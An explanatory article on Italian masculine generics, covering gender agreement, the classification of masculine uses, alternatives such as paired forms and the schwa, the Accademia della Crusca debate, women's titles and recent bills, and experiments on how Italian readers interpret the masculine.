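# Masculine generics in Italian and gender bias in language technology

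## How Italian marks gender and when it uses the masculine

Italian has two grammatical genders, masculine and feminine, and most sentences about people show one or the other. Speakers use the masculine for men. By convention, they also use it for mixed groups of men and women, for a person whose gender they do not know, and often for a woman in a prestigious post. The same convention applies to non-binary people (those who are not exclusively men or women), who have no form of their own in standard Italian. A masculine generic is a masculine form that refers to people who are not men or are not known to be men.

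Italians have argued over masculine generics since the 1980s, and the debate now includes computing. Programs that translate into Italian or write it learn from existing Italian text, which contains these generics, and they tend to use the masculine even where nothing in their input calls for it. Measuring that tendency depends on details of Italian grammar, starting with which words are marked for gender.

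### Gender and agreement

In linguistics, a gender is a class of nouns that is reflected in the form of other words. *Genere e igiene verbale* (Thornton, 2022), a study of new Italian endings, illustrates this with the word "lama". "Un vecchio lama" is an old Tibetan monk, and "una vecchia lama" is an old blade. Only the article and the adjective differ. Articles, adjectives and participles take the gender of the noun or person they refer to, which is called agreement.

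The gender of Italian nouns for things is arbitrary. Giusti and Zanoli's *Disaccordi di genere* gives the example of two flowers, the masculine "garofano" (carnation) and the feminine "rosa" (rose). Nouns for people normally take the person's gender, even when their ending suggests the other. "Papa" (pope), for example, is masculine although it ends in -a, the usual feminine ending. The endings are still a strong clue. In a dictionary count that Thornton reproduces, 99% of nouns in -o are masculine and 86.8% of nouns in -a are feminine, while nouns in -e split 50.9% to 40.6%. Thornton argues that, strictly, gender belongs to the noun and not to its last vowel, but many speakers perceive the vowels themselves as marking male and female. Proposals to replace those vowels with a new one are based on this perception.

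Agreement spreads a single choice over many words. The sentence "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" means "All the senators have been informed":

| Word | Meaning | Gender it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tutti | all | masculine |
| i | the | masculine |
| senatori | senators | masculine |
| sono | are (English "have") | none |
| stati | been | masculine |
| informati | informed | masculine |

In "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" ("All the senators have been informed"), five of the six words are masculine. For a group of women, all five change, giving "Tutte le senatrici sono state informate." The English sentence would stay the same.

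Present-tense verbs in Italian do not mark gender, and many adjectives in -e, such as "felice" (happy), have one form for everybody. Whether a past participle agrees with the subject depends on the auxiliary verb. With "essere" (to be) it does, so a man says "sono andato" (I went) and a woman says "sono andata". With "avere" (to have) it usually does not, so anyone can say "ho dormito" (I slept). But the participle can agree with an object pronoun before the verb, so a woman may say "mi hanno portata all'ospedale" (they took me to the hospital). Because Italians mostly leave out subject pronouns, the final vowel of a participle may be the only sign of the speaker's gender.

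When one word has to agree with nouns of different genders, it normally takes the masculine. Thornton writes the rule as m + f = m and gives the example "la forchetta e il coltello sporchi" ("the dirty fork and knife"), where "sporchi" is masculine plural although "forchetta" is feminine. Rosola, Frenda and colleagues (2023) observe in *Beyond Obscuration and Visibility* that one man is enough to make the word for a group of people masculine, but one woman never makes it feminine.

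The rule is a little less absolute than grammar books suggest. Thornton collected newspaper and television examples in which a word agrees with the nearest noun instead. In the news caption "Crollate abitazioni, ospedali, alberghi" (houses, hospitals and hotels collapsed), the participle is feminine because it agrees with "abitazioni", the noun next to it. Thornton knew of no figures on how common this is. Course notes from the Università di Cagliari show the same pattern with people in "Gianni, Paolo, Roberta e Sara sono partite" (Gianni, Paolo, Roberta and Sara left), where the participle is feminine although two of the four are men.

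### Nouns for people

How much work it takes to change or avoid a masculine depends on the noun.

- Many nouns change their last vowel: "ragazzo/ragazza" (boy, girl), "maestro/maestra" (schoolteacher), "cameriere/cameriera" (waiter, waitress).
- Nouns in -tore usually have a feminine in -trice: "senatore/senatrice", "attore/attrice", "vincitore/vincitrice" (winner).
- Others add -essa to the masculine, as in "professore/professoressa". "Dottore" ends in -tore but belongs here, with "dottoressa".
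- Some have one form and two articles: "il giudice" and "la giudice" (judge), "il cantante" and "la cantante" (singer). A few of these split in the plural, so that "giornalista" (journalist) gives "giornalisti" and "giornaliste". Before a vowel even the article stops helping: "l'insegnante" is a teacher of any gender.
- A small group has a fixed gender and fits anyone. "La persona" and "la vittima" (victim) are always feminine, "il membro" (member) and "il personaggio" (character) always masculine. Agreement follows the noun, so a man who is a victim takes feminine adjectives in that sentence.
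- A few pairs are simply different words, like "padre" and "madre".

According to Rosola and colleagues, the vast majority of Italian nouns for living beings change their ending to mark gender. School grammars teach these changes as rules. For example, Raffaello Digitale's *Dal maschile al femminile* gives -essa for many professions and noble titles. However, the Cagliari notes record that "soldatessa" (woman soldier) is sometimes ironic or disparaging, and they also list "la soldata".

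The word "epicene" has two senses in Italian linguistics. Thornton uses it only for nouns of fixed gender, like "la persona". Many linguists, including Rosola and colleagues, use it for nouns that have one form but can take either a masculine or a feminine article.

### The masculine beyond men

In *GFG*, a set of tests for Italian language models, Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) list four uses of the masculine besides referring to men: for mixed groups, unknown or unspecified people, women (typically in prestigious roles) and people outside the two genders. They label text using a three-way classification from Rosola and colleagues.

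An overextended masculine is a masculine form that refers to a mixed group, such as "i cittadini" for citizens of several genders or "tutti i senatori" for a chamber that includes women.

A generic masculine refers to someone unknown or unspecified, as in "il candidato deve avere tutti i requisiti" (the candidate must meet all the requirements). It is common in rules and laws. Article 575 of the Italian criminal code, for example, punishes whoever causes the death of "un uomo", literally "a man", which here means any human being. It also occurs in ordinary questions such as "Chi è arrivato?" (who has arrived?), where the participle is masculine even though the speaker doesn't know who has arrived. The similar term "masculine generic" is broader and covers every use in which the masculine stands for people other than men.

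It can be hard to tell whether a masculine form refers to a group or to an unspecified person. Annotators who labelled university documents for Frenda and colleagues marked some phrases, such as "alcuni docenti" (some teachers), as both overextended and generic.

An incongruous masculine refers to a person known not to be a man, as in "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi" (full professor Maria Rossi) or "il ministro del turismo, Daniela Santanché". Standard Italian has feminine forms for both titles. Bachis and Mondani (2026), in *«Per il benessere di chi lavora»*, a study of Italian university statutes, quote the linguist Cecilia Robustelli on how odd this usage is. Italian grammar requires the feminine for a woman, so the masculine title breaks a rule that speakers otherwise follow.

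Using a masculine title for a woman also makes agreement unstable. Thornton looked at newspaper sentences about Letizia Moratti, mayor of Milan from 2006 to 2011, whom journalists called "il sindaco". The article before the title was always masculine, but the verb phrase could be feminine, as in "si è convertita" (converted), or masculine, as in "si è scomodato" (took the trouble). Relative and personal pronouns were feminine. This fits a pattern that the linguist Greville Corbett described across many languages, in which agreement becomes more likely to follow the person rather than the noun as one moves from articles and adjectives to the predicate, then to relative pronouns, then to personal pronouns. A count of masculine forms in such sentences will therefore depend on which words it includes.

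A masculine form is also incongruous when it refers to someone known to be non-binary, as in "Alex è arrivato", because it does not match the person. This is harder to correct than "il professore Maria Rossi", which a writer can change to "la professoressa Maria Rossi". The feminine "arrivata" would be just as wrong for Alex, and standard Italian has no third form of the participle. The writer has to rephrase the sentence or use an ending from outside standard grammar.

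Linguists disagree about whether the overextended and generic uses of the masculine are neutral in meaning or lead readers to think of men. The classification applies either way, because it is based only on whom a form refers to.

### Ways around the masculine

For a woman whom the text names, the alternative is the feminine. For mixed groups and unknown people there are more options, and Rosola and colleagues arrange them along two lines. A writer can show the genders or hide them, and can do either with forms that standard Italian already has or with new ones. Their example is "il vincitore" (the winner). The sentence "Il vincitore riceverà un premio" (the winner will receive a prize) then comes out in four ways:

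| | Showing gender | Hiding gender |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forms | Il vincitore o la vincitrice riceverà un premio. | Chi vincerà riceverà un premio. |
| New forms | Il vincitore, la vincitrice o lə vincitorə riceverà un premio. | Lə vincitorə riceverà un premio. |

Some writers replace gendered endings with the schwa (ə), a vowel like the first sound of English "about"; Rosola and colleagues use an asterisk instead. Researchers call such new endings neomorphemes. Paired forms name both genders, as in "il vincitore o la vincitrice". Neutral wording, technically called conservative obscuration, uses standard Italian that does not show gender, such as "chi vincerà" ("whoever wins"). Writers also mix the methods, as in "lə vincitore o vincitrice", which has a new ending on the article and then a pair of nouns.

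Each method has practical drawbacks. Neutral wording often requires changes elsewhere in the sentence. If "i docenti devono partecipare" (the teachers must take part) becomes "il corpo docenti deve partecipare" (the teaching staff must take part), the verb must change from plural to singular. Paired forms can be written in full, as in "tutte le funzionarie e tutti i funzionari" (all the women and men officials), but Thornton says many people find this heavy. The short version, "tutti/e i/le funzionari/e", is hard or impossible to read aloud.

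Even when a writer pairs the masculine and feminine nouns, the words that agree with them still need a gender. Robustelli advises journalists to use a masculine participle, as in "il ministro e la ministra sono andati", to keep the sentence light. The statute of the University of Trento doubles the participle as well ("candidati/e"). New gender-neutral endings help only with words whose ending marks gender. "Giudice" has the same form for men and women, so only its article needs to change, and a new ending can't neutralize "padre" and "madre", which differ at the start of the word.

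Official Italian has taken up little of this. Bachis and Mondani examined the statutes of Italy's 61 public universities and found only five that apply strategies against the masculine generic. They then counted the words for people in a sample. At Milano-Bicocca, 79% were masculine and 21% neutral. At Trento, which rewrote its statute in 2024, 6% were masculine, 24% were neutral, and the rest were paired forms. Bachis and Mondani attribute the similar shares of neutral wording to bureaucratic style, which favours phrases like "personale docente" (teaching staff) for reasons unrelated to gender. Neutral wording in an Italian document is therefore weak evidence that its writers were trying to avoid the masculine.

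The University of Bologna took a different approach. Its statute is 75% masculine by the same count, and one clause states that the masculine, when used alone for brevity, includes everyone.

### What English leaves open

Machine translation systems, such as Google Translate and DeepL, are programs that translate text from one language into another. A large language model is a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) trained on very large quantities of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting one word after another. People use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to translate as well as to write.

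Training data are the texts from which a program learns. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains that a language model's training data come mostly from the internet. A dedicated translation system learns mainly from sentences paired with their translations. A prompt is the question or instruction a user gives the model, sometimes with a few worked examples. The wording of a prompt can change the answer, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out, but the prompt does not retrain the model.

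The grammar causes most difficulty in translation from English. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translated text, gives two examples. "I am a nurse" becomes "sono un infermiere" or "sono un'infermiera", and "I am happy" becomes "sono contento" or "sono contenta". In both cases, the translator cannot tell from the English which form to use.

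The classic account of the problem, Jakobson's *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), discusses translating "I hired a worker" into Russian. The translator has to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian has a separate noun for each. An English speaker might find the question irrelevant or indiscreet. Jakobson concluded that languages differ far more in what their speakers must express than in what they can. An Italian translator must make the same choice, between "un operaio" and "un'operaia". Context often settles it, since a "she" in the next line is enough.

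An English sentence is an ambiguous source when it does not show the gender of a person whom Italian would normally mark for gender. Rescigno and colleagues count "I", "you" and words like "parent" as ambiguous when the sentence gives no other clue to gender. They treat most personal names the same way because they consider names unreliable evidence of gender.

When the English source is ambiguous, Italian can sometimes leave gender unmarked too. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) says only that gender that is implicit in English "often" has to become explicit in Italian. "I am happy", for example, can be translated as "sono felice", which fits any speaker. Frenda and colleagues translate "I am glad to know such knowledgeable doctors" with "felice" for "glad" and "un personale medico" (a medical staff) for "doctors", which leaves the gender of both the speaker and the doctors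 unmarked. Finding such wording takes deliberate effort, and a system that stays close to the English will more often choose a word with separate masculine and feminine forms.

A system produces a masculine default when it picks the masculine although the input gives no gender. It can also use gender inconsistently. Rescigno and colleagues reproduce an Italian version of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" that describes the same "you" with the feminine "asciutta" (dry) and, a few words later, the masculine "bravo" (nice).

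## The dispute over whether the masculine is neutral

Both sides agree that Italians use the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose gender they do not know, but they disagree about its effect. Defenders hold that "i cittadini" refers to citizens without indicating their gender, while critics hold that it brings men to mind and hides women. This dispute is often confused with a separate one about what to call a woman who is a minister or a mayor, but the two questions can have different answers. For example, the Accademia della Crusca, Italy's best-known language academy, defends "i cittadini" and also recommends "la ministra" for a woman minister.

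An equal opportunities committee at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, asked the Accademia della Crusca how to write judicial documents. The academy, based in Florence, gives advice but cannot enforce it. Its reply, *Risposta al quesito sulla scrittura rispettosa della parità di genere* (2023), contains most of the arguments for current usage.

### The masculine as the unmarked form

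Linguists call one member of a pair "unmarked" when speakers also use it where the difference between the two doesn't matter. In English, "old" is unmarked and "young" is marked, so "How old is the baby?" does not suggest that the baby is old. On this account the Italian masculine has a narrow use, for men, and a broad one, for people in general, and context tells the listener which one the speaker means. The Crusca gives the everyday example of someone shouting "Scendete tutti da quella barca" ("Everyone off that boat") as the boat sinks. The speaker is also addressing the women, and adding "tutte" would be comic. The Italian Constitution gives rights to "cittadini", and women have those rights too.

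Marazzini (2023), in *L'Accademia della Crusca e il linguaggio di genere*, describes a speech given by a student representative at the University of Florence in February 2022. She opened in the feminine, meaning it to cover men as well, but the audience misunderstood and she had to explain. Marazzini, who was then the Crusca's president, concluded that even people who reject the system cannot escape it. He also noted that she soon slipped back into the masculine, with phrases like "siamo l'università con meno laureati" (we are the university with the fewest graduates).

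The episode does show that Italian has a convention. Listeners expect that a masculine plural may include women, but do not expect a feminine plural to include men. Critics accept that this convention exists and object to it. A listener can also know that "tutti" includes women and still picture mostly men. The masculine is therefore neutral in the sense its defenders need only if its broad use does not lead readers to think more of men than of women. That has to be tested by experiment, because grammar cannot settle it. In a passage that Bachis and Mondani quote, Anna Thornton judges that a considerable body of experiments has already shown that readers of languages with two genders take the supposedly generic masculine to mean men.

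The University of Trento used the student's device in an official text in March 2024, when it approved a general regulation that uses the feminine for every post and every person, men included. Its drafters chose a single gender because they found that paired forms made the text heavy. The rector, Flavio Deflorian, said that as a man he felt excluded when he read it, and that this made him think about how women might feel. A defender of the masculine could fairly reply that men may feel left out by "le professoresse" because Italian has no convention that it includes them, so the rector's reaction is poor evidence about how women read "i professori".

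### Grammatical gender and social gender

Another defence is that grammatical gender is a formal mechanism of the language, often unrelated to sex. "La sentinella" (sentry) is feminine even when the sentry is a man, and "il soprano" is traditionally masculine although the singer is usually a woman. The Crusca cites the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and the philologist Georges Dumézil for this view. If this view is right, the masculine gender of "i cittadini" (citizens) does not imply that the citizens are men.

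However, "sentinella" belongs to a small group of nouns with a fixed gender. Most nouns for people change with the person's gender, and the Crusca itself relies on this when it tells courts to write "magistrata" for a woman magistrate. When a noun has separate forms for men and women, readers have a reason to infer gender that they don't have with "sentinella". The formal view is therefore a good answer to the claim that Italian grammar is thoroughly sexist, but few of the critics make that claim. Vera Gheno and Gigliola Sulis, two scholars who favour reform, say in *How to boost Italian, in general* that only the use of the language is sexist, not the language itself.

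The Crusca also doubts that language filters how people perceive reality, and cites the linguist Andrea Moro's work on the subject. Some reformers do claim that it does, but the case against masculine generics does not depend on that claim. It requires only that people who read "i candidati" think of men more often than people who read a neutral phrase, which could be true even if language did not affect perception in general.

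### Length and consistency

Paired forms like "lavoratori e lavoratrici" (male and female workers) make a text longer, and under Italian procedural law documents should be clear and concise. The Crusca considers these forms suitable for speeches but wants as few of them as possible in legal writing. It prefers neutral wording, such as "il personale" (the staff) for "i dipendenti" (the employees), and accepts the masculine plural where neutral wording is impossible. It does not accept the masculine singular, except when the term refers to an office in the abstract, as "Presidente del Consiglio dei ministri" does in the Constitution. So the academy defends the overextended masculine more fully than the generic masculine.

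The alternatives to the masculine lengthen some phrases more than others. Bill 1752 before the Italian Senate, *Disposizioni in materia di linguaggio non discriminatorio in ambito giuridico e amministrativo* (Valente, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), would rewrite parts of the legal codes. It proposes replacing "al conducente di" (to the driver of) with "a chi conduce" (to whoever drives), which is no longer than the original. But in the article on when a judge must withdraw from a case, it doubles a series of nouns, so that "tutore" (guardian) becomes "tutrice o tutore" and "curatore" becomes "curatrice o curatore".

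The same article also illustrates what the reformers dislike. It currently requires a judge to withdraw if "egli stesso o la moglie" (he himself or his wife) has certain ties to one of the parties or their lawyers. Even if the masculine is unmarked, "la moglie" is not neutral, so whoever wrote the article was picturing a man.

Removing the overextended masculine can make texts longer. Bachis and Mondani argue that it can also make administrative texts harder to read, although they studied the wording of university statutes and did not test readers. Some institutions keep the masculine and add a notice instead. The Università Politecnica delle Marche explains at the foot of every page of its website that it uses the masculine only to keep the text simple and that it means everyone. Such a notice settles whom the words legally cover, but it can't guarantee that readers will think of everyone.

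Marazzini adds that people who pair masculine and feminine forms rarely do it consistently. An election programme in his city had "cittadini e cittadine" and "studenti e studentesse", but also plain "i commercianti" (shopkeepers) and "i professionisti" (professionals). He suspects that such lapses depend on how writers regard different occupations. Inconsistent pairing may even be worse than none, because "i professionisti" next to "lavoratori e lavoratrici" could seem to mean only men.

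### Sabatini and the charge that the masculine hides women

The criticism of masculine generics in Italy goes back to Alma Sabatini, an English teacher and feminist activist who sat on a national equality commission in the prime minister's office. Her "Raccomandazioni per un uso non sessista della lingua italiana" ("Recommendations for a non-sexist use of the Italian language"), published in 1986, was aimed at schools and their publishers. The state printing office published a longer study, *Il sessismo nella lingua italiana*, the following year, as Bertini Malgarini (2023) recounts in *Nota linguistica*. Sabatini's aim, quoted in the *Intervista a Cecilia Robustelli*, was to suggest "alternatives compatible with the system of the language", not to invent a new grammar.

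Her main advice, which many later guidelines repeat, was this:

- Do not treat the masculine as neutral. For mixed groups, name both genders.
- Use feminine job titles for women.
- Leave out the article before a woman's surname. Italians often say "la Rossi" for a woman but plain "Rossi" for a man.
- Let adjectives agree with the majority of the nouns, or with the nearest one, instead of always with the masculine.

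Sabatini also objected to lopsided vocabulary. Rosola and colleagues give the example of "grazioso" (pretty), which Italians hardly ever use of men.

The Crusca lists most of these principles without endorsing them all. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Crusca, 'improper' women's name decree* presents the one about surnames as the academy's own advice. But the Crusca thinks the objection to "la Rossi" has little basis, and says public language should respect it because so many people now share it. It also notes that, without the article, readers of "La presenza di Rossi in aula" (Rossi's presence in court) can't tell whether Rossi is a man or a woman.

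Robustelli considers Sabatini important because she taught Italians to recognise usages that hide women or show them in secondary roles. "Hide" can mean several things here, each of which needs different evidence.

In its weakest sense, the claim is about information, and it is true as a matter of grammar. "Le senatrici hanno votato" means that everyone who voted was a woman, while "I senatori hanno votato" leaves open whether any women voted. A defender can reply that most sentences don't need to include that information.

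A stronger version of the claim is that readers see "i senatori" and forget the women. This is an empirical claim, and it contradicts the argument that the masculine is the unmarked form. The strongest version, which Valente and colleagues put forward, is that erasing women from language has helped build the stereotypes that keep them out of public office. Even clear evidence that readers picture men would not establish this, because people could picture men on reading "i senatori" and be no less willing to elect a woman.

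The senators' best example is Article 583-bis of the criminal code, on female genital mutilation. It refers to the victim as a "cittadino italiano" or "straniero" (Italian citizen or foreigner), both masculine, although the victim cannot be a man. Their amendment corrects this, but it also uses the feminine for the perpetrator ("da cittadina italiana o da straniera"). Men can commit this crime too, and since the feminine does not conventionally include men, a court might read the new text as excluding them. The senators have a weaker case against "omicidio" (homicide), which they want to replace because it comes from the Latin "homo", which they translate as "man". "Homo" meant a human being, and the Latin word for a man was "vir".

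In its general reply to Sabatini's tradition, the Crusca says that the tradition's principles come partly from a radicalisation linked to cultural fashion. That may be so, but where the principles came from has little bearing on whether they are right.

### Whether masculine generics are unjust

If experiments showed that people reading masculine generics think of women as readily as of men, much of Sabatini's case would fail, though some moral objections would remain.

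One argument against the masculine generic is about the rule itself, under which a single man in a group changes "tutte" to "tutti". Even if nobody ever misunderstood this, a critic could still say that the rule gives men's presence a weight that women's never has, and that public bodies should not write by it. The European Parliament's 2018 guidelines on gender-neutral language similarly advise against wording that implies that one sex or gender is the norm. This argument rests on the moral premise that a convention can slight people whatever its effects, which no experiment could confirm or refute.

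The Crusca answers that the masculine plural, properly understood, is a way to include people, not to dominate them. It even calls the masculine plural the best way for people of all genders and orientations to feel represented. Whether they do feel represented is a factual question that a survey could help answer, but the Crusca cites none.

Another objection concerns non-binary people. The philosopher Martina Rosola takes Italian as her case study in *Linguistic Hermeneutical Injustice* (2025). People suffer hermeneutical injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, when a gap in the shared means of understanding leaves them unable to make sense of an important part of their experience or to explain it to others. Rosola examines cases in which a word's gender differs from the person's gender, including references to non-binary people and to women in traditionally male professions.

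For non-binary people, the problem is that standard Italian has only masculine and feminine forms. This objection depends on whether being called by the wrong gender is a harm and whether rewording is an adequate way to avoid it, not on how readers interpret masculine plurals. Rewording is manageable on a form or in a letter, but avoiding every gendered participle in conversation might be exhausting.

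The unmarked masculine can cover a non-binary person in a group, but not a single person whom the speaker knows to be non-binary. The Crusca proposes no form for this case and rules out the schwa and the asterisk in legal writing. The paired forms Sabatini recommends make women visible, but they name only two genders. Neutral wording leaves nobody out, but it doesn't make women visible. People who agree that the masculine is unjust can therefore still disagree about what should replace it.

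### Women's titles

When a text names a woman, ordinary grammar supports a feminine title such as "la ministra Rossi", because nouns for people take the person's gender and the feminine form either exists or is easy to make. This argument does not involve the question of mixed groups or depend on whom readers picture when they see a masculine noun.

The Crusca recommends feminine titles "senza esitazioni" (without hesitation) and gives rules for forming them. A woman lawyer is "avvocata", a woman mayor "sindaca" and a woman prefect "prefetta". Nouns in -sore take -sora, as in "assessora" (a member of a local government). "Presidente" needs only a feminine article. Established forms in -essa, such as "studentessa" (student), remain in use. "Avvocatessa" also exists, but the Crusca lists "avvocata". It makes an exception for honours such as "cavaliere del lavoro", a title for distinguished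 business people that has so far stayed masculine even for women.

People often object that the new forms sound wrong. In *Vecchie e nuove questioni di genere nel contesto della consulenza linguistica*, Setti quotes one of the first questions on gender that the Crusca's advice service received, in October 2002. The person asking had seen "la sindaca" and "la ministro" in newspapers and wanted to know whether this was evolution or just ignorance. "La ministro" breaks the rules by putting a feminine article before a masculine noun, but "la sindaca" follows them. Gheno and Sulis say that Sabatini had listed forms like "la sindaca" as regular but little used, and that they spread, despite mockery, as women entered the professions.

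Usage is still unsettled. At the ceremony in Florence where the student spoke in the feminine, Marazzini heard speakers address the university minister, Cristina Messa, as "ministra", "ministro" and "signora ministro". The astronomer Marina Orio reports in *Fighting for Gender-Fair Language at the National Institute of Astrophysics of Italy* that some scientists and news media have recently begun to use masculine titles for women in professions where the feminine had been normal.

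Some women prefer masculine titles. The television presenter Luciana Littizzetto rejected the new feminines in a 2015 newspaper column and joked that, for equality's sake, the Accademia della Crusca ("crusca" means "bran") should add wheat germ to its name. Patrizia Bertini Malgarini, a linguist, signed her 2023 note on non-discriminatory language as "Direttore" of her department, though that may be the official name of the post.

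The best-known case is Giorgia Meloni, who became Italy's first woman prime minister in October 2022. Her office's first statement, on 23 October, put the masculine "il" before her formal title, "Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri", and a letter from her to parliament did the same the next day, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2022). She explained why in a speech to the Chamber of Deputies on 25 October, recorded in *Meloni* (Jakhnagiev, 2022). She said she had never thought that the greatness of women's freedom lay in being called "capatrena", and that she had worked on more concrete things.

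Three days later a circular told all ministries to call her "il Signor Presidente" (Mr President). Minervini (2024) reproduces it in *Il Presidente Giorgia Meloni* and describes it as Meloni's own request. But as Amante, Fonte and Jones (2022) reported for Reuters in *Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, says*, her office issued a statement the same day saying that she did not want the title and that ministries should ignore it. The statement said government protocol experts had recommended it. She was rejecting "Signor", not the "il" she had chosen earlier.

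"Capatrena" is a mock feminine of "capotreno" (train conductor). The joke is good, but it is a poor argument because the usual feminine is "la capotreno", and "la presidente" requires no new word. Meloni also argues that titles matter less than practical gains, but a person could hold that view and still say "la presidente", since it takes no extra effort.

A better argument for the masculine is that it names the office, not the woman who holds it. The Crusca accepts this when a text discusses the office in the abstract, but not when the text names the person who holds it. Some women may also avoid the feminine because it can sound less serious, as "soldatessa" sometimes does. That worry is reasonable for certain words in -essa, but it is weaker for "la giudice", where only the article changes.

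Another question is whether a woman's own preference should decide the gender of her title. The linguist Vera Gheno, quoted in The Irish Times' *Mr or Mrs President?* (2022), says that people who use the masculine now are making "a political choice". Perhaps they are, but people are entitled to make political choices about their own titles. Anyone who thinks non-binary people should decide how others refer to them needs a reason to deny Meloni the same choice. One possible reason is that an official title belongs partly to the public, which has an interest in a consistent rule.

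### Official guidance and attempts to legislate

Official and academic advice has been fairly steady on women's titles for forty years. It differs mainly on mixed groups.

| Source | Mixed groups | A woman's title |
|---|---|---|
| Sabatini, 1986–87 | Paired forms | Feminine |
| Cassese's style code, 1993 | Paired forms or collective nouns; limited use of the masculine | Feminine |
| Accademia della Crusca, 2023 | Neutral wording, otherwise the masculine plural | Feminine |
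| Valente and colleagues, 2025 (bill) | "Donne e uomini" (women and men) or "genere umano" (humankind) | Feminine, compulsory for public bodies |

The 1993 code, by the jurist Sabino Cassese, was a writing manual for public offices. Bachis and Mondani summarise its advice and also list the education ministry's 2018 guidelines on gender in administrative Italian and the European Parliament's guidelines from the same year. Robustelli reprints the ministry's text in *Lingua italiana e questioni di genere*. In its own rules, the Università di Macerata quotes guidance that public offices should write "persone" instead of "uomini" and "lavoratori e lavoratrici" instead of "lavoratori". Regional bodies have also published guidelines, such as the Consiglio regionale della Calabria's *Linee guida linguaggio inclusivo* (2024), which has separate sections on the inclusive masculine plural, doubled forms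 and feminine titles.

Manfredi Potenti, a senator from the right-wing League, drafted a bill to ban feminine "neologisms" for state offices, military ranks and professional titles in public documents. Prima Pagina News (2024) reports that the bill reached the Senate on 11 July 2024 and that its stated aim was to preserve the integrity of Italian. VelvetMag (2024) reports a proposed fine of up to 5,000 euros, while 9colonne reports 5,000 to 10,000. The Università di Brescia called the proposal a serious attack on the principle of non-discrimination and said the banned words would have included "sindaca" (woman mayor) and "rettrice" (woman rector). The term "neologism" fits "rettrice" poorly, since the word follows the same pattern as "attrice" (actress).

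By 22 July the League had disowned the draft as Potenti's personal initiative and called for its withdrawal. Paolo D'Achille, who had succeeded Marazzini as president of the Crusca, told Il Sole 24 Ore that the bill was "certainly improper". He added that laws on language should have the widest possible support and should never be ideological.

Bill 1752, which Valente and three other senators of the centre-left Democratic Party introduced on 22 December 2025, would do the reverse. Besides rewriting the codes, it would require public administrations to match every title to the holder's sex. Official documents would have to call Meloni "la Presidente", whatever she prefers. The bill refers only to women and men and makes no provision for non-binary people.

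Its sponsors presented it to the press on 16 July 2026 under the slogan "Il maschile neutro è un inganno" ("The neutral masculine is a deception"), as Radio Radicale's recording of the event shows. The next day the conservative newspaper il Giornale, in *"Persona" al posto di "uomo"* (2026), dismissed it as another "woke" battle far from Italians' real problems.

Opponents of reform often complain that activists are imposing a way of speaking on everyone else. Gheno and Sulis answer that new forms give speakers more options without removing any. That is a good defence of voluntary guidelines, but it doesn't work for bill 1752, which would oblige public offices to use certain forms, just as Potenti's draft would have forbidden them. For now, most of the activity is still voluntary. Il Giornale's *Il maschile inclusivo è discriminazione* (2026) reported in September that the association of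 municipalities in Veneto was organising a four-hour course for public offices that would target, among other things, the exclusive use of the masculine.

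## Experiments on how Italian readers understand the masculine

To find out whether "i camerieri" (the waiters) makes readers think of men, researchers give people a small task, such as judging whether one sentence can follow another or choosing a picture, and infer from the answers whom the readers had in mind. Psychologists have done this many times in French and German, but Safina found very few such studies in Italian, and none on how alternatives to the masculine affect whom readers imagine (*Exploring the applicability and effectiveness of gender-sensitive language*, doctoral thesis, University of Naples).

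Someone who reads "i camionisti" (the lorry drivers) may think of men because the grammar is masculine or because most lorry drivers are men. To separate the effect of grammar from that of stereotypes, the Italian experiments use scores from a 2014 study by Misersky and colleagues, who asked speakers of seven languages to estimate the proportions of women and men in 422 roles. The scores run from 0 (only men) to 1 (only women). Lorry drivers score 0.15, journalists 0.48 and care workers 0.88.

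### Women among "i camerieri"

The larger of Safina's two experiments repeats in Italian a French study that Tibblin and colleagues published in 2023. Safina recruited and paid 130 native Italian speakers online in April 2024, and kept the answers of 115 after excluding those who were too slow or made too many mistakes. Their average age was 33, and about half were men. Their attitudes to gender-sensitive language were fairly evenly spread (37% negative, 34% neutral, 29% positive). This spread is useful because people who support reform may give the answer they think they ought to.

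In one trial, the reader sees "I camerieri della trattoria attraversavano la strada" (the waiters from the trattoria were crossing the road) and presses the space bar. A second sentence then replaces the first: "Poiché era previsto brutto tempo, diverse donne avevano l'ombrello" (because bad weather was forecast, several women had umbrellas). According to the instructions, the people in the second sentence are some of those in the first. The reader presses "yes" or "no", as quickly and accurately as possible, to indicate whether the second sentence is a plausible continuation. Other readers see the same pair with "diversi uomini" (several men) instead of "diverse donne".

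Each reader judged 22 such pairs, half about women and half about men, mixed with 44 others. Most of the 44 made no sense, so that "yes" was not always the right answer. All 22 nouns had stereotype scores close to the middle, between 0.45 and 0.55. Each reader saw only one of four forms: the masculine, paired forms, neutral wording or the schwa.

Safina's statistical model estimates the odds of a "yes", meaning the number of "yes" answers for every "no". For men after the masculine, the odds were 13.56 to 1, which is a 93% chance. For women after the masculine, they were 0.21 times as high (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.33), or about 2.8 to 1, which is a 74% chance. The same arithmetic gives the results for the other forms, for a typical reader and a typical noun:

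| Form | Example | "Yes" to men | "Yes" to women | Odds for women divided by odds for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | i nuotatori (the swimmers) | 93% | 74% | 0.21 |
| Paired forms | i nuotatori e le nuotatrici | 93% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Neutral wording | la squadra di nuoto (the swimming team) | 95% | 92% | 0.59 |
| Schwa | ə nuotatorə | 79% | 83% | 1.31 |

The gap between women and men was statistically significant only after the masculine form (p < 0.001). Because the nouns had no strong gender stereotype, the masculine form is the most likely cause. This is the best Italian evidence against the claim that the masculine plural has a neutral effect on readers.

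In the raw answers, readers accepted women after a masculine such as "i camerieri" 216 times out of 312 (69%), which is also evidence that the masculine can include women by convention. But they included women less readily than they included men. The effect is small by the usual thresholds (a partial eta squared of 0.02, where 0.01 counts as small and 0.06 as medium). The form, the gender in the second sentence and the reader's attitudes together explain 9% of the variation in the answers. Differences between individual readers and nouns explain much more.

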